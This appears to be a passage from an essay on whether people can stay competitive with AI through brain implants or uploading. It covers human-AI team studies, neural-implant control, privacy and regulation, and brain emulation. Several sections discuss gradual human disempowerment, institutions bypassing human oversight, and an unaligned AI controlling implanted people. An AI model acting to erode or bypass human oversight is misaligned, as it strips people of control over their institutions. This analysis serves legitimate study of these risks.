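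Correspondence chess players may use computers freely and can think about a move for days, so a human partner has every chance to contribute. In 2017, human ideas could still win games. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a move Edwards played that year against the Russian correspondence champion. Players and engines had both overlooked it because it seems at first to let Black win a piece. After neural-network engines arrived, strong tournaments began to end without a single win.

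Edwards became world correspondence champion in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from what must have been an opponent's clerical error, and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Only one of the other 120 games in the final was won through ordinary play. Edwards thinks humans' main remaining hope is to manoeuvre slowly, planning further ahead than the engines do. He tried this in the final, but his plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is long enough for the opponent to claim a draw.

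Human partners also used to choose between programs that disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reports that this stopped being useful once engines became strong enough, and that a program took over the choice when new kinds of engine made it matter again. Engines are now far stronger than people. In 2025, an engine that began each game a knight down beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in fast online games (*Man and machine*, The Spectator, 2025).

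The case against human partners is somewhat weaker than the draws suggest. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so a person who improved on a nearly perfect engine would have few chances to show it, and most work has no such limit. But the players had days for each move, so they were useless because they had nothing left to add, not because they were slow. Someone who only copies the engine's moves will also draw, and in that sense keeps up with it.

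### Experiments on human-AI teams

Outside chess, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, dated 2020 to mid-2023, that had measured people, AI and the two together on the same task. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. They did worse than whichever partner was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

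The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed the people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One group of experimenters had obtained both results with the same set-up and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They were right about fake hotel reviews only 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems.

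Teams lost 0.27 on tasks where they chose between set options. They gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, but this estimate comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference. This weakens the case that an implant would help mainly by delivering the AI's reasons faster. However, the review left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where a hybrid might be most useful, and the AI systems it covered are now several years old.

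Tong reviewed the field in January 2026, found the same split between judgement and creation, and drew a conclusion that favours merging. Tong argues that teams do badly because people treat the AI as an outside adviser and trust it too much or too little, and that lasting gains would come once the AI became an internal part of a person's thinking. An implant might well reduce this friction. But someone who stops second-guessing a better AI only matches its accuracy, and has to catch its mistakes to do better.

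Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state that condition exactly. They consider yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a scan shows an injury, in which the person and the AI each reach a judgement before a final decision. If the final decision follows the two whenever they agree, then

$$\text{accuracy of pair} - \text{accuracy of AI} = P(\text{right override}) - P(\text{wrong override}),$$

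where an override is a case in which the person's judgement prevails over the AI's. A pair whose AI is the better partner therefore beats both partners if, and only if, the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

Campagner and colleagues compared doctors, AI and the two together on seven sets of medical decisions, five of which used a simulated AI. In one study, radiologists reading knee scans overrode the AI 440 times and were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their final accuracy was 77 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the AI alone. The pair beat both partners in only three of the seven studies. In all three, the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, though by just one percentage point in a study of spinal X-rays. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and the doctors' overrides did more harm than good, a pattern the researchers call the "dominance trap".

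As AI improves, a human partner has a harder time making it more accurate. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and its partner corrects that mistake but also overrules two correct answers. The pair is now wrong twice in 1,000 cases, double the AI's error rate alone. This doesn't rule out a human contribution, since a person might have information that the AI lacks, but the person would need to be extremely good at knowing when to overrule it.

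### The shrinking biological share

Kurzweil accepts that the human part of a hybrid would fall behind. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argued that biological intelligence has an essentially fixed capacity, while the artificial part would at least double every year. If the two parts began equal, the biological share after t years would be

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^t},$$

or about a thousandth after ten years and a billionth after thirty. This doesn't trouble Kurzweil, who regards the artificial part as human too. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis drew a darker conclusion from similar reasoning in *The Artilect War* (2005). He argued that even a grain of sufficiently advanced computing material would outperform the brain around it by so much that the cyborg would really be a machine in human disguise.

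A person who does a small share of the computation could still have a large share of the control. A ship's pilot supplies almost none of the power that moves the ship, but can steer it because the engines have no destination of their own and the pilot knows the channel. An article in The Conversation, replying to Musk, considered leaving the brain to check whether the machine's decisions were ethical, but questioned how it could do so when the machine draws on data at a scale no brain can comprehend.

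Someone might instead extend the brain itself, so that its capacity was no longer fixed. niplav mentions that brain interfaces might give people enough access to their own brains to improve them repeatedly, which might make a separate superintelligence unnecessary. Extra memory would improve the quality of thought, but neurons would still limit its speed, since even the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about a hundred metres a second. Replacing neurons with faster artificial parts would remove that limit, as would uploading the mind to fast enough hardware.

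Moravec doubted that speed alone would let even a human mind running on a computer keep up with AI. In his 1992 essay "Pigs in Cyberspace", he compared such a mind to someone in a diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. An AI could work with data directly, while the human mind would need a simulated body and data presented as things it could see and handle, which it would then have to turn back into abstract ideas. All of that takes computing time. Moravec expected such minds to give up the simulated body to save money, and then to replace their inner workings piece by piece with more efficient programs. A mind that replaced enough of itself could compete, but little of it would still be human. His argument assumes that competition is fierce enough for every inefficiency to matter, as it might be among minds that can copy themselves. An upload with a secure income could afford to keep its simulated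 body.

### Whether institutions would still need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people who fall behind AI shouldn't count on being looked after. Votes and consumer choices give people some control over governments and companies, but these institutions also serve people because they need their work and taxes. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials can't ignore them all for long, and a company has to keep its workers willing to turn up. As AI takes over people's work, governments and companies have less reason to serve them.

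This could happen without any AI rebelling. A company that insists on careful human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. People might at first lose only relative power while growing richer in absolute terms, but later be unable to get what they need. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state would reliably step in, because it too would come to depend less on its citizens.

Institutions also treat people well for reasons other than needing them. Many governments spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for saying too little about the social institutions they rely on. The pressure described in the argument is real, but how strong it would be is an open question.

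Merging with AI would restore the need for people only if the human part of the hybrid contributed something that an employer or government could not get more cheaply from AI alone. Connecting a person to an AI through an implant doesn't by itself create such a contribution. A company that can rent an AI for a task has no reason to pay extra for the same AI with a person attached. The person might own the AI and live on what it earns, but they could do that without an implant.

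The bottleneck benefits people in one way, because human work is scarce and valuable as long as nobody can do without it. In the 100-hour project, the human's five hours take up nearly all the time, so anyone who could do them faster would be worth a great deal. But that also gives everyone a strong reason to find a way to do without human work.

Including a person in a team with AI does not guarantee human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work expresses different values from those of people working unaided, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from human values even though every team includes a person.

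### Staying influential without keeping up

A defender of merging can reply that hybrids need influence but don't need to outperform AI. The owner of a company is rarely its fastest worker, and shareholders can dismiss a manager who knows far more than they do. A hybrid who understood the main choices might control AI in the same way. This works as long as courts and officials uphold the owner's rights, so it depends on the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

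Law could also require humans to take part. Chess is an encouraging example, because ordinary tournaments ban engines and still draw an audience. But that audience wants to see humans play, while a patient mostly wants the right diagnosis. If a rule made work 500 times slower, companies would press for exemptions or move to a country without it. A lighter rule, such as requiring human consent only for the largest decisions, would slow work less and so have a better chance of lasting.

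Such a rule could also remain in law but stop having any effect. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Each time, people lose some of the skill they would need to object, until they have votes and formal authority but no power. The argument is theoretical, and it is more a reason to write the law well than to do without one. The law could, for instance, require the people who approve decisions to practise making them unaided, and give them enough time to refuse.

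Slower AI development would help with both speed and influence. A person paired with an AI that is ten times faster than people can nearly compete with the AI alone, so the longer AI stays near that level, the longer hybrids can earn a living and learn which decisions they handle well. Delay alone would not stop the gap from opening later, particularly if implants keep improving as slowly as they have. But governments could use the time to decide which decisions must have a human's final approval, while employers and states still need people enough to listen to them.

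## Who would hold power over people with implants

A law that requires a human to approve important decisions does little good if someone else controls that human. An implant could give that control to the company that made it, the state, an employer or an attacker, and niplav adds an unaligned AI to this list. Each one's control would depend on whether it can read from the brain, write to it or switch the device off. Whoever can update the software may also be able to change what the device reads or writes.

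Users have little say in how their implants work. *The Borg are coming*, a short online post, points out that the designer and the surgeon choose where an implant reads and writes, and under what conditions.

| Who | Access they would need | What they can do with present devices |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Updating, or just the power to stop supporting the device | Collect signals, lock the software, end repairs |
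| The state | Reading, plus writing if it wants to punish or reward | Order companies to hand over stored data |
| An employer | Reading, or only the power to hire and promote | Detect drowsiness with a headset |
| An attacker | A wireless connection to the device | Exploit flaws like those that researchers have found in pacemakers |

### Companies that stop supporting their implants

So far, the best-documented harm companies have done to people with neural implants has come from abandoning the devices, not misusing them. The American company Second Sight sold a retinal implant, the Argus II, that let blind people see patches of light. More than 350 people received one, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, which summarizes an IEEE Spectrum investigation. The company began phasing out the device in 2019. In March 2020 it laid off more than 80 of its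 108 employees and stopped offering upgrades, which patients said they learned second-hand.

When one user's video processing unit broke that November, he had to track down a refurbished one himself. Second Sight said it still had a few external parts and was giving doctors remote support. Users could keep an implant that might fail at any time and interfere with MRI scans, or have a risky operation to remove it. Science Friday describes the sudden failure of one user's implant. Barbara Campbell was changing trains in New York at rush hour and was about to go down a flight of stairs when her implant beeped and the patches of light disappeared.

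Rita Leggett, the Australian woman who told Gilbert that she and her seizure-warning device had become one, lost it when its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. The Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* reports that she was having about three seizures a month when she joined the 15-person trial. The warnings gave her time to take a drug, and she had no seizures during the two-year trial. Her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to buy the implant. *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026) explains that the company refused to sell, partly because the implant had proprietary parts. She was the last participant to have the device removed.

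*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert et al., 2023) says the removal "robbed" Leggett of abilities she had gained from the implant. Marcello Ienca, a co-author, compared it to taking out an organ without consent. He thinks that if a device has become part of someone, only medical necessity could justify removing it against their will. But the battery lasted just three years, and there was no longer a company to replace it or monitor the device. A right to keep the implant would soon have left Leggett with a device that no longer worked, so she also needed someone to maintain it if she was to go on living as she had.

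In *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned*, Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues list eight companies whose implants lost support, at least for a time. One of them, Autonomic Technologies, collapsed in 2019. More than 700 people had its stimulator for severe headaches, but they and their doctors could no longer use the proprietary software that adjusted it. They regained access only after another company bought the rights. NeuroControl closed in 2001, ending support for a device that had let more than 250 people with paralysed hands grasp things again.

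American law gives little help to people who lose support for their implants. Saver and Saver explain that courts usually judge malpractice by the profession's normal practice, and sponsors of implant trials have typically offered little support afterwards. Losing a device also often causes no physical injury of the kind courts look for. Participants can give up any claim to later support when they consent to a trial, although in one study about a third of participants couldn't remember discussing the matter a few days or weeks later. Saver and Saver propose that sponsors set money aside for later care and that makers follow common technical standards, so that other companies could service their devices. They also warn that rules for neural implants alone could discourage useful treatments, because some other therapies carry similar risks.

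People who bought an implant for enhancement might keep the manufacturer's support but have to pay more and more for it. In *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) worry about app stores for the brain and monthly subscriptions. They argue that the principle that nobody may own another person's body, which emerged from the abolition of slavery, should apply to devices that have become part of someone. This would stop a company from repossessing an implant, but the user would still depend on the company for updates. Replacing an obsolete spinal cord stimulator can cost about $40,000. If replacing a brain implant cost the same, a company could charge a user nearly $4,000 a year more than its rivals for ten years before switching became cheaper. It could charge even more if the user was afraid of another operation.

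### Brain data, employers and attackers

A company can learn a lot about its customers from implants that only record brain activity. Synchron, which makes the mesh that sits in a blood vessel, sees its devices as a means of "population-level neural data collection" for training AI, according to Bublitz and colleagues. Most current interfaces record from the motor cortex, so their signals reveal attempted movements and speech much better than beliefs. But companies can store the recordings and analyse them again when decoders improve. HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and some of their business partners, so it may not cover signals that go straight to the implant's maker.

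Removing the implant doesn't delete this data. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, found no study of the legal questions about data raised by removing a device. A state or an employer could get the recordings from the company without access to the implant.

Some mining and trucking firms already use headbands that detect fatigue from electrical activity at the scalp. An employer has a good reason to check whether a driver is falling asleep, but similar equipment could record how often an office worker's attention wanders. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a 2026 review of the risks of AI at work, describes brain-computer interfaces as still "generally theoretical" in workplaces and lists loss of autonomy and privacy among the dangers.

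An attacker would most likely use the same wireless connection as the implant's maker. Security researchers have found weaknesses in pacemakers, and in 2017 the manufacturer Abbott released a software fix for about 465,000 of them in the United States. American regulators knew of no patients harmed by an attack. A similar flaw could expose private signals from an implant that reads them, or cause direct harm through one that delivers stimulation. Kouvas and colleagues add that abandoned implants no longer receive updates. A company's bankruptcy can therefore leave its former customers open to attack years later.

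Some people who want to merge with machines may not care about this protection. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* asks whether companies should be free to sell them devices without security controls. Adults are free to take many risks with their own minds, but an insecure implant that steers a car or opens a company's accounts puts other people at risk too, which is a good reason to require basic security even for users who don't care about it.

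### Whether implants could make a dictatorship permanent

Rafferty (2021) argues that brain interfaces could let a totalitarian state last indefinitely. Such a state can watch what people do, but it has trouble finding opponents who hide their views, including those in its own leadership. An interface that read thoughts could expose them before they acted. One that wrote to the brain could punish disloyal thoughts with pain, or make people unable to feel anger at the state. Companies would develop the technology gradually, for good medical reasons, and a government could then take over devices people already had.

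Rafferty also thinks this would shift the balance between countries, because democracies could still collapse while dictatorships no longer would. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that each year a democracy has a probability p of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a probability q of becoming a democracy. In the long run, the share of countries that are democracies settles at

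$$\frac{q}{p+q}.$$

If democracies have a 1 per cent chance of becoming dictatorships in a given period, and dictatorships have a 2 per cent chance of becoming democracies, two-thirds of countries will be democratic in the long run. If implants cut the dictatorships' chance to 0.1 per cent, only about 9 per cent will be. This would be a disaster even if the dictatorships were not permanent. However, the model assumes that every dictatorship gets implants that work.

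Rafferty's cautious estimate of the risk over the next hundred years multiplies five probabilities: 70 per cent that the technology arrives and becomes popular, 30 per cent that some governments use it to control their populations, 5 per cent that totalitarian rule spreads across the world, 90 per cent that it then reaches everyone, and 90 per cent that it lasts:

$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.0085,$$

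or a little under 1 per cent. The 5 per cent is the least certain of these, and if the true figure were 0.5 per cent, the total would fall tenfold as well. It is more useful to ask what a government would actually have to do.

A state that wanted to control its population through implants would first have to implant a great many people. As of 2026, fewer than 200 people have permanent brain-computer interfaces for controlling movement or devices, according to Saver and Saver. If a surgical team could implant five people a day, 250 days a year, 800 teams would need ten years to implant ten million people, a fifth of a country of 50 million. A rich state with automated surgery might manage that. But a dictator might need to control only the 100,000 officers, guards and officials who could mount a coup, and eight teams could implant them in ten years.

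The smaller scheme would also be affordable. At $40,000 each, 100,000 implants would cost $4 billion, while ten million would cost $400 billion. Phones, cameras and informers are a far cheaper way to monitor the general population, so implants would have to reveal much more to justify the expense.

Accuracy is a greater difficulty, because working out whether someone is loyal is much harder than working out which story they are hearing. Present decoders also mostly learn from users who cooperate. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues used a brain scanner to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or imagined, after about 16 hours of scanning per person. Participants could defeat the decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. The researchers have since cut the training time to about an hour, so this protection may not last.

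Even a very accurate loyalty test would flag many innocent people. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 officials were plotting, and that the test caught 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and 999 loyal officials. A ruler who punished them all would remove about ten supporters for every enemy and give the remaining supporters a reason to turn against the ruler.

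The evidence that a state could shape thought is weaker still. Rafferty supports the claim that stimulation could reinforce or discourage behaviour by citing experiments on mice whose neurons researchers had genetically altered to respond to light. Stimulation can produce fear or pain in people, but nobody knows a pattern of stimulation that would produce affection for a particular leader. A cruel government might not need one, because it could use an implant to cause someone pain whenever an informer reported them, without reading their thoughts. This part of Rafferty's scenario is the closest to what devices can already do.

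People would also resist. They could refuse the operation, damage the device or leave the country, although resistance would be much harder once an implant could punish them for it. The ruler would still depend on the surgeons and engineers who ran the system. If guards obeyed whoever controlled their implants, a rival could take power by seizing the controls, and deputies would have strong reason to fight over them when the ruler died. So implants might help a dictatorship survive longer, but Rafferty's argument gives much less reason to think it would last for ever.

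### The pressure to get an implant

In a democracy, people could come under pressure to get an implant without anyone forcing them. According to the report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Phoenix told his TED audience that "someone you work with will get it first". Suppose that being better equipped than colleagues is worth 3 points to a worker, being worse equipped is worth −3, and surgery and dependence on the maker are worth −2. The worker then gets 1 point if only they have an implant, −2 if everyone has one, −3 if only their colleagues do, and 0 if nobody does.

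| This worker's choice | Colleagues have no implants | Colleagues have implants |
|---|---|---|
| No implant | 0 | −3 |
| Implant | +1 | −2 |

Whatever coworkers do, this worker is better off with an implant. But everyone else can reason the same way, so they all end up at −2 instead of the 0 they would have had if nobody had got one. Bublitz and colleagues compare the problem to doping in sport.

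The outcome would be different if implants also made people more productive. If each implant added g to its user's result regardless of what colleagues did, workers who all had one would each end up with g − 2, a net gain if g is greater than 2. The pressure to get an implant is harmful when its main benefit is getting ahead of other people. Safer and cheaper implants would spread more easily because fewer workers would have a reason to refuse, but each worker would also lose less by getting one.

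At present, a healthy worker would gain almost nothing from a brain implant, since the best ones are about as fast as a computer mouse. Still, in a Pew Research Center survey that Saver and Saver cite, 56 per cent thought it would be bad for society if people used brain chips to process information.

Governments could forbid employers to require implants or ask about them. That would protect employees from direct demands, but an employer could still promote whoever produced the most. It would not protect freelancers, who have to compete with rivals whatever those rivals use. Sports authorities face a similar problem with performance-enhancing drugs, so they ban the drugs themselves and test for them. An implant would be much easier to detect than most drugs.

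### Inequality between users and everyone else

Implants could also divide people who have them from people who can't afford them or don't want them. Saver and Saver foresee stigma on both sides, with some people looking down on those who decline enhancement and others regarding the enhanced as less than human. A common reply to the concern about affordability is that new technologies start as luxuries and become cheap, as mobile phones did within a few decades. In 2000 a year of HIV treatment cost more than $10,000, and within about ten years generic manufacturers were selling standard combinations for roughly $100.

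These examples show that high initial prices need not last, but neither product requires a surgeon. Cochlear implants are a closer comparison. In 1969, a surgeon fitted the first one that a patient's body did not reject, and the worldwide total did not reach one million until about 2022. Most people don't need a cochlear implant, which limited demand, but cost and the need for specialists also slowed its spread. A brain implant might become cheap to manufacture while surgery, adjustments and replacements remained expensive. Interfaces that required no surgery could spread much more like phones.

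HIV drugs became cheap partly because campaigners, generic manufacturers and governments fought for lower prices, and many people died before they could get treatment. Nobody would die for lack of an enhancement implant, but people who had one ten years before everyone else could use that time to get better jobs, property and political influence, which they would keep when prices fell.

Low prices do little for people who decline implants for reasons other than cost. As phones spread, banks, employers and public services began to assume that everyone had one, which made life harder for people who didn't. Cheap implants would reduce the inequality between rich and poor, but they could similarly increase the pressure on people who object to the technology itself. Someone with religious objections or a fear of surgery might find it easier to live in a society where implants remained rare.

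### What the law covers

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the change, later sued the American company Emotiv over a consumer headset that recorded his brain's electrical activity. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The ruling shows that a court can enforce such a protection against a foreign company. The case concerned stored data, so the court did not decide whether a maker may change an implant's software, charge for it or switch it off.

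In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses or intends to use it to identify people. California's lets consumers see, delete and limit the use of data measured from their nervous system, but it excludes conclusions that a company draws from other information, such as how a person types. Montana's extends a law on genetic privacy and relies more on consent. All four laws regulate the data that companies collect from the nervous system, but not what a device may write to the brain, who controls updates or how long a company must support its implants.

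Three Democratic senators announced the MIND Act in September 2025. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies use neural data and where existing law is inadequate. As proposed, it would not itself ban any use of that data. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers medical and consumer devices, calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use by children and young people, and warns against monitoring workers' productivity. It is the broadest of these measures, but it is not legally binding.

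The largest regulatory gap is for implants in healthy adults. According to Bublitz and colleagues, no country had clear and specific rules for them in 2025. The European Union had put non-medical brain stimulators that work from outside the skull in its highest risk class, but had postponed rules for implants. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration might have authority over enhancement implants because they require surgery. But Saver and Saver point out that the agency usually looks at medical risks such as bleeding and infection. It is poorly equipped to judge how much an improved memory is worth, or whether one person's implant would put pressure on their colleagues.

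Bublitz and colleagues therefore propose a moratorium on selling non-medical implants until researchers can test how the devices affect thought and emotion under realistic conditions. They acknowledge that moratoria have a mixed record and that developing such a test could take years. Patients could still receive medical implants. A moratorium would remove much of the pressure on workers to get implants in any country that enforced it, though they might still have to compete with people abroad who had them.

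## Copying or replacing the brain, and whether the person survives

Replacing a person's neurons with faster parts, or uploading their mind, would remove the bottleneck of a slow biological brain, which remains in any less extensive merger with AI. But both procedures end with the biological brain gone, so they are worth having only if the person survives and still feels something.

### How an upload would be made

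Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described the usual plan for copying a brain in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). The first step is to preserve the brain, which kills the person if they are still alive. Technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels to bond the proteins in place. Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy reported in 2015 that they had preserved rabbit and pig brains this way, then deep-cooled them, and could still see the connections between cells under a microscope.

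A machine then cuts the brain into slices about 40 nanometres thick, two thousand times thinner than a hair, and an electron microscope photographs each one. Software lines up the pictures and traces every neuron from slice to slice, while people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons signal to which others through junctions called synapses. Researchers must then work out how each cell responds to its inputs and program a computer to calculate all the signals from moment to moment. The simulated brain also needs a body, real or simulated, to supply sensory input and carry out its commands.

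Sandberg and Bostrom didn't know how much detail the computer would have to reproduce. They estimated that it would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second to reproduce the neurons' spikes, 10²⁵ to include the chemistry inside each cell, and 10⁴³ to follow individual molecules. Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap guessed that the answer lay between the first two, which differ by a factor of ten million.

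An upload also has to produce its behavior through the right internal process. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would remember the event or report that it had forgotten.

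A realistic model of a human brain could be useful to scientists without being a copy of any particular person. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train such a model on data that scientists will collect over five years.

### From worms to mice

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have made the most progress with small animals.

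| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All of it, in about ten worms | Reproduce some basic behaviour in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with corrections under way | Reproduce particular circuits, such as one for eye movement |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All of it, in a female brain and a male brain with its nerve cord | Predict responses involved in feeding and grooming |
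| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex | Imitate small regions |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Run networks of similar size with simplified neurons |

The male fly's map covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). It is the first map to show a fly's brain and nerve cord connected through an intact neck, so researchers can trace signals from the eyes to the legs.

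In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close. They showed film clips to a mouse and recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons. They then cut the same piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices over 12 days, with people watching the machine around the clock. Five microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices, and software found more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, though people have checked only some of the neurons. A human brain is over a million times larger than that piece, and those five microscopes would need more than half a million years to photograph it.

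Newer methods should make brain mapping much faster and cheaper. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping a whole mouse brain could take 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading alone. The essay's author, who worked on the 2025 emulation report, now thinks five years and $100 million would be enough. A polymer can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size so that the connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes, protein labels can give each neuron its own colour, and Google has built software that corrects tracing errors. Scaling up the $100 million estimate by number of neurons, a human brain would cost about $120 billion to map, or nearly $300 billion if scaled by volume.

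The essay's author expects many readers to live to see a human brain running on a computer, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. The 312 neuroscientists surveyed by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues for a study published in 2025 were more doubtful, with a median guess of about 2045 for a worm and 2125 for a human. Better AI could bring these dates forward. But an AI that could do decades of neuroscience in a few years would itself be close to superintelligence, so people hoping to upload themselves before superintelligence arrives would probably be too late.

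### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A common way to simulate a neuron is to treat it like a leaking bucket. Signals from other neurons fill it, some of the charge leaks away, and the neuron fires and empties when the level reaches a threshold. In its simplest form, the voltage V of neuron i follows

$$\tau\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j(t),$$

where s is the signal arriving from neuron j, w is the strength of the connection from j to i, and τ is how slowly the charge leaks away. A connectome identifies the pairs of neurons for which w isn't zero, and the number and size of the synapses suggest roughly how large it is. It doesn't directly give the threshold or τ. It may not even show whether a signal makes the next neuron more likely to fire or less, because some neurons release chemicals that do both. Nor does a still picture contain the rules by which connections change when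 the animal learns.

Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's wiring since 1986, so the worm is the best animal for testing how much these gaps matter. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to switch on neurons one at a time in 113 living worms while recording the others. They tested 23,433 pairs and found a reliable effect in 1,310. They then built a model from the wiring and used it to predict the responses. Pairs with a strong predicted response tended to have a stronger measured one, but over all pairs the model did worse than predicting the same average response for every pair.

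Adjusting the strength of the wired connections, and whether each one excited or inhibited the next neuron, to fit the measurements improved the agreement, but it was still poor. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since responses varied between trials and between worms. But Randi and colleagues also found signals travelling between neurons with no direct connection. Neurons release small proteins, called neuropeptides, that drift through the fluid between cells until they reach a neuron with a matching receptor. In mutant worms that couldn't release them this way, signals matched the wiring somewhat better. The draft map in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* suggests that this "wireless" network is dense, and that biologists have hardly studied some of its most connected neurons.

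These results don't rule out emulation. The swelling method can label particular proteins, so a future scan might record the receptors as well as the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying worms, fish and flies to learn how a cell's structure predicts its behaviour, then applying those rules to larger brains in which nobody can record every neuron. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, so even the first step needs better instruments.

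If the scan can't show how one of a person's cells behaves, the programmers will have to use the average for cells of that type. The upload may then be a normal, healthy mind that differs from the person's in many small ways, which is a risk for someone who wants to survive. The fly brain maps suggest that small differences can matter. Fewer than 5 per cent of the neurons in the male fly's brain are specific to males or differ in form from the female's, but males and females respond quite differently to some of the same stimuli.

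Copying or replacing a brain may not preserve the person's memories. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, about 70 per cent of neuroscientists agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. Respondents disagreed about which physical details store memories, and their median estimate was a 40 per cent chance that anyone could extract a memory from a preserved brain.

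### The fly that a company claimed to have uploaded

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust from its antennae and began to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. A few days later its chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

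Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest project, which joined published models of a fly's brain and body. The brain model contains some 140,000 simplified neurons, in which input builds up and gradually leaks away. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the software activates its taste neurons, runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, and then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. A real fly has more than a thousand such neurons. One of the neurons the software reads sets forward speed, and others control steering. Separate programs, already trained to imitate a walking fly, then move the legs. Eon concedes that the visual activity in the video is "somewhat decorative", and that learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

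The walking is therefore weak evidence about the brain. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could have produced much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into steps, and Eon simulated none of them.

Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington made the same point by experiment. Her team connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to the virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the simulated worm nervous system made the fly walk. Brunton's method may differ from Eon's, because Eon says it chose the links between brain and body by hand, although the article reports that Eon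 also used training. In either case, realistic walking can't show that a brain model is right. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told the magazine that the fly was "not a full blown copy".

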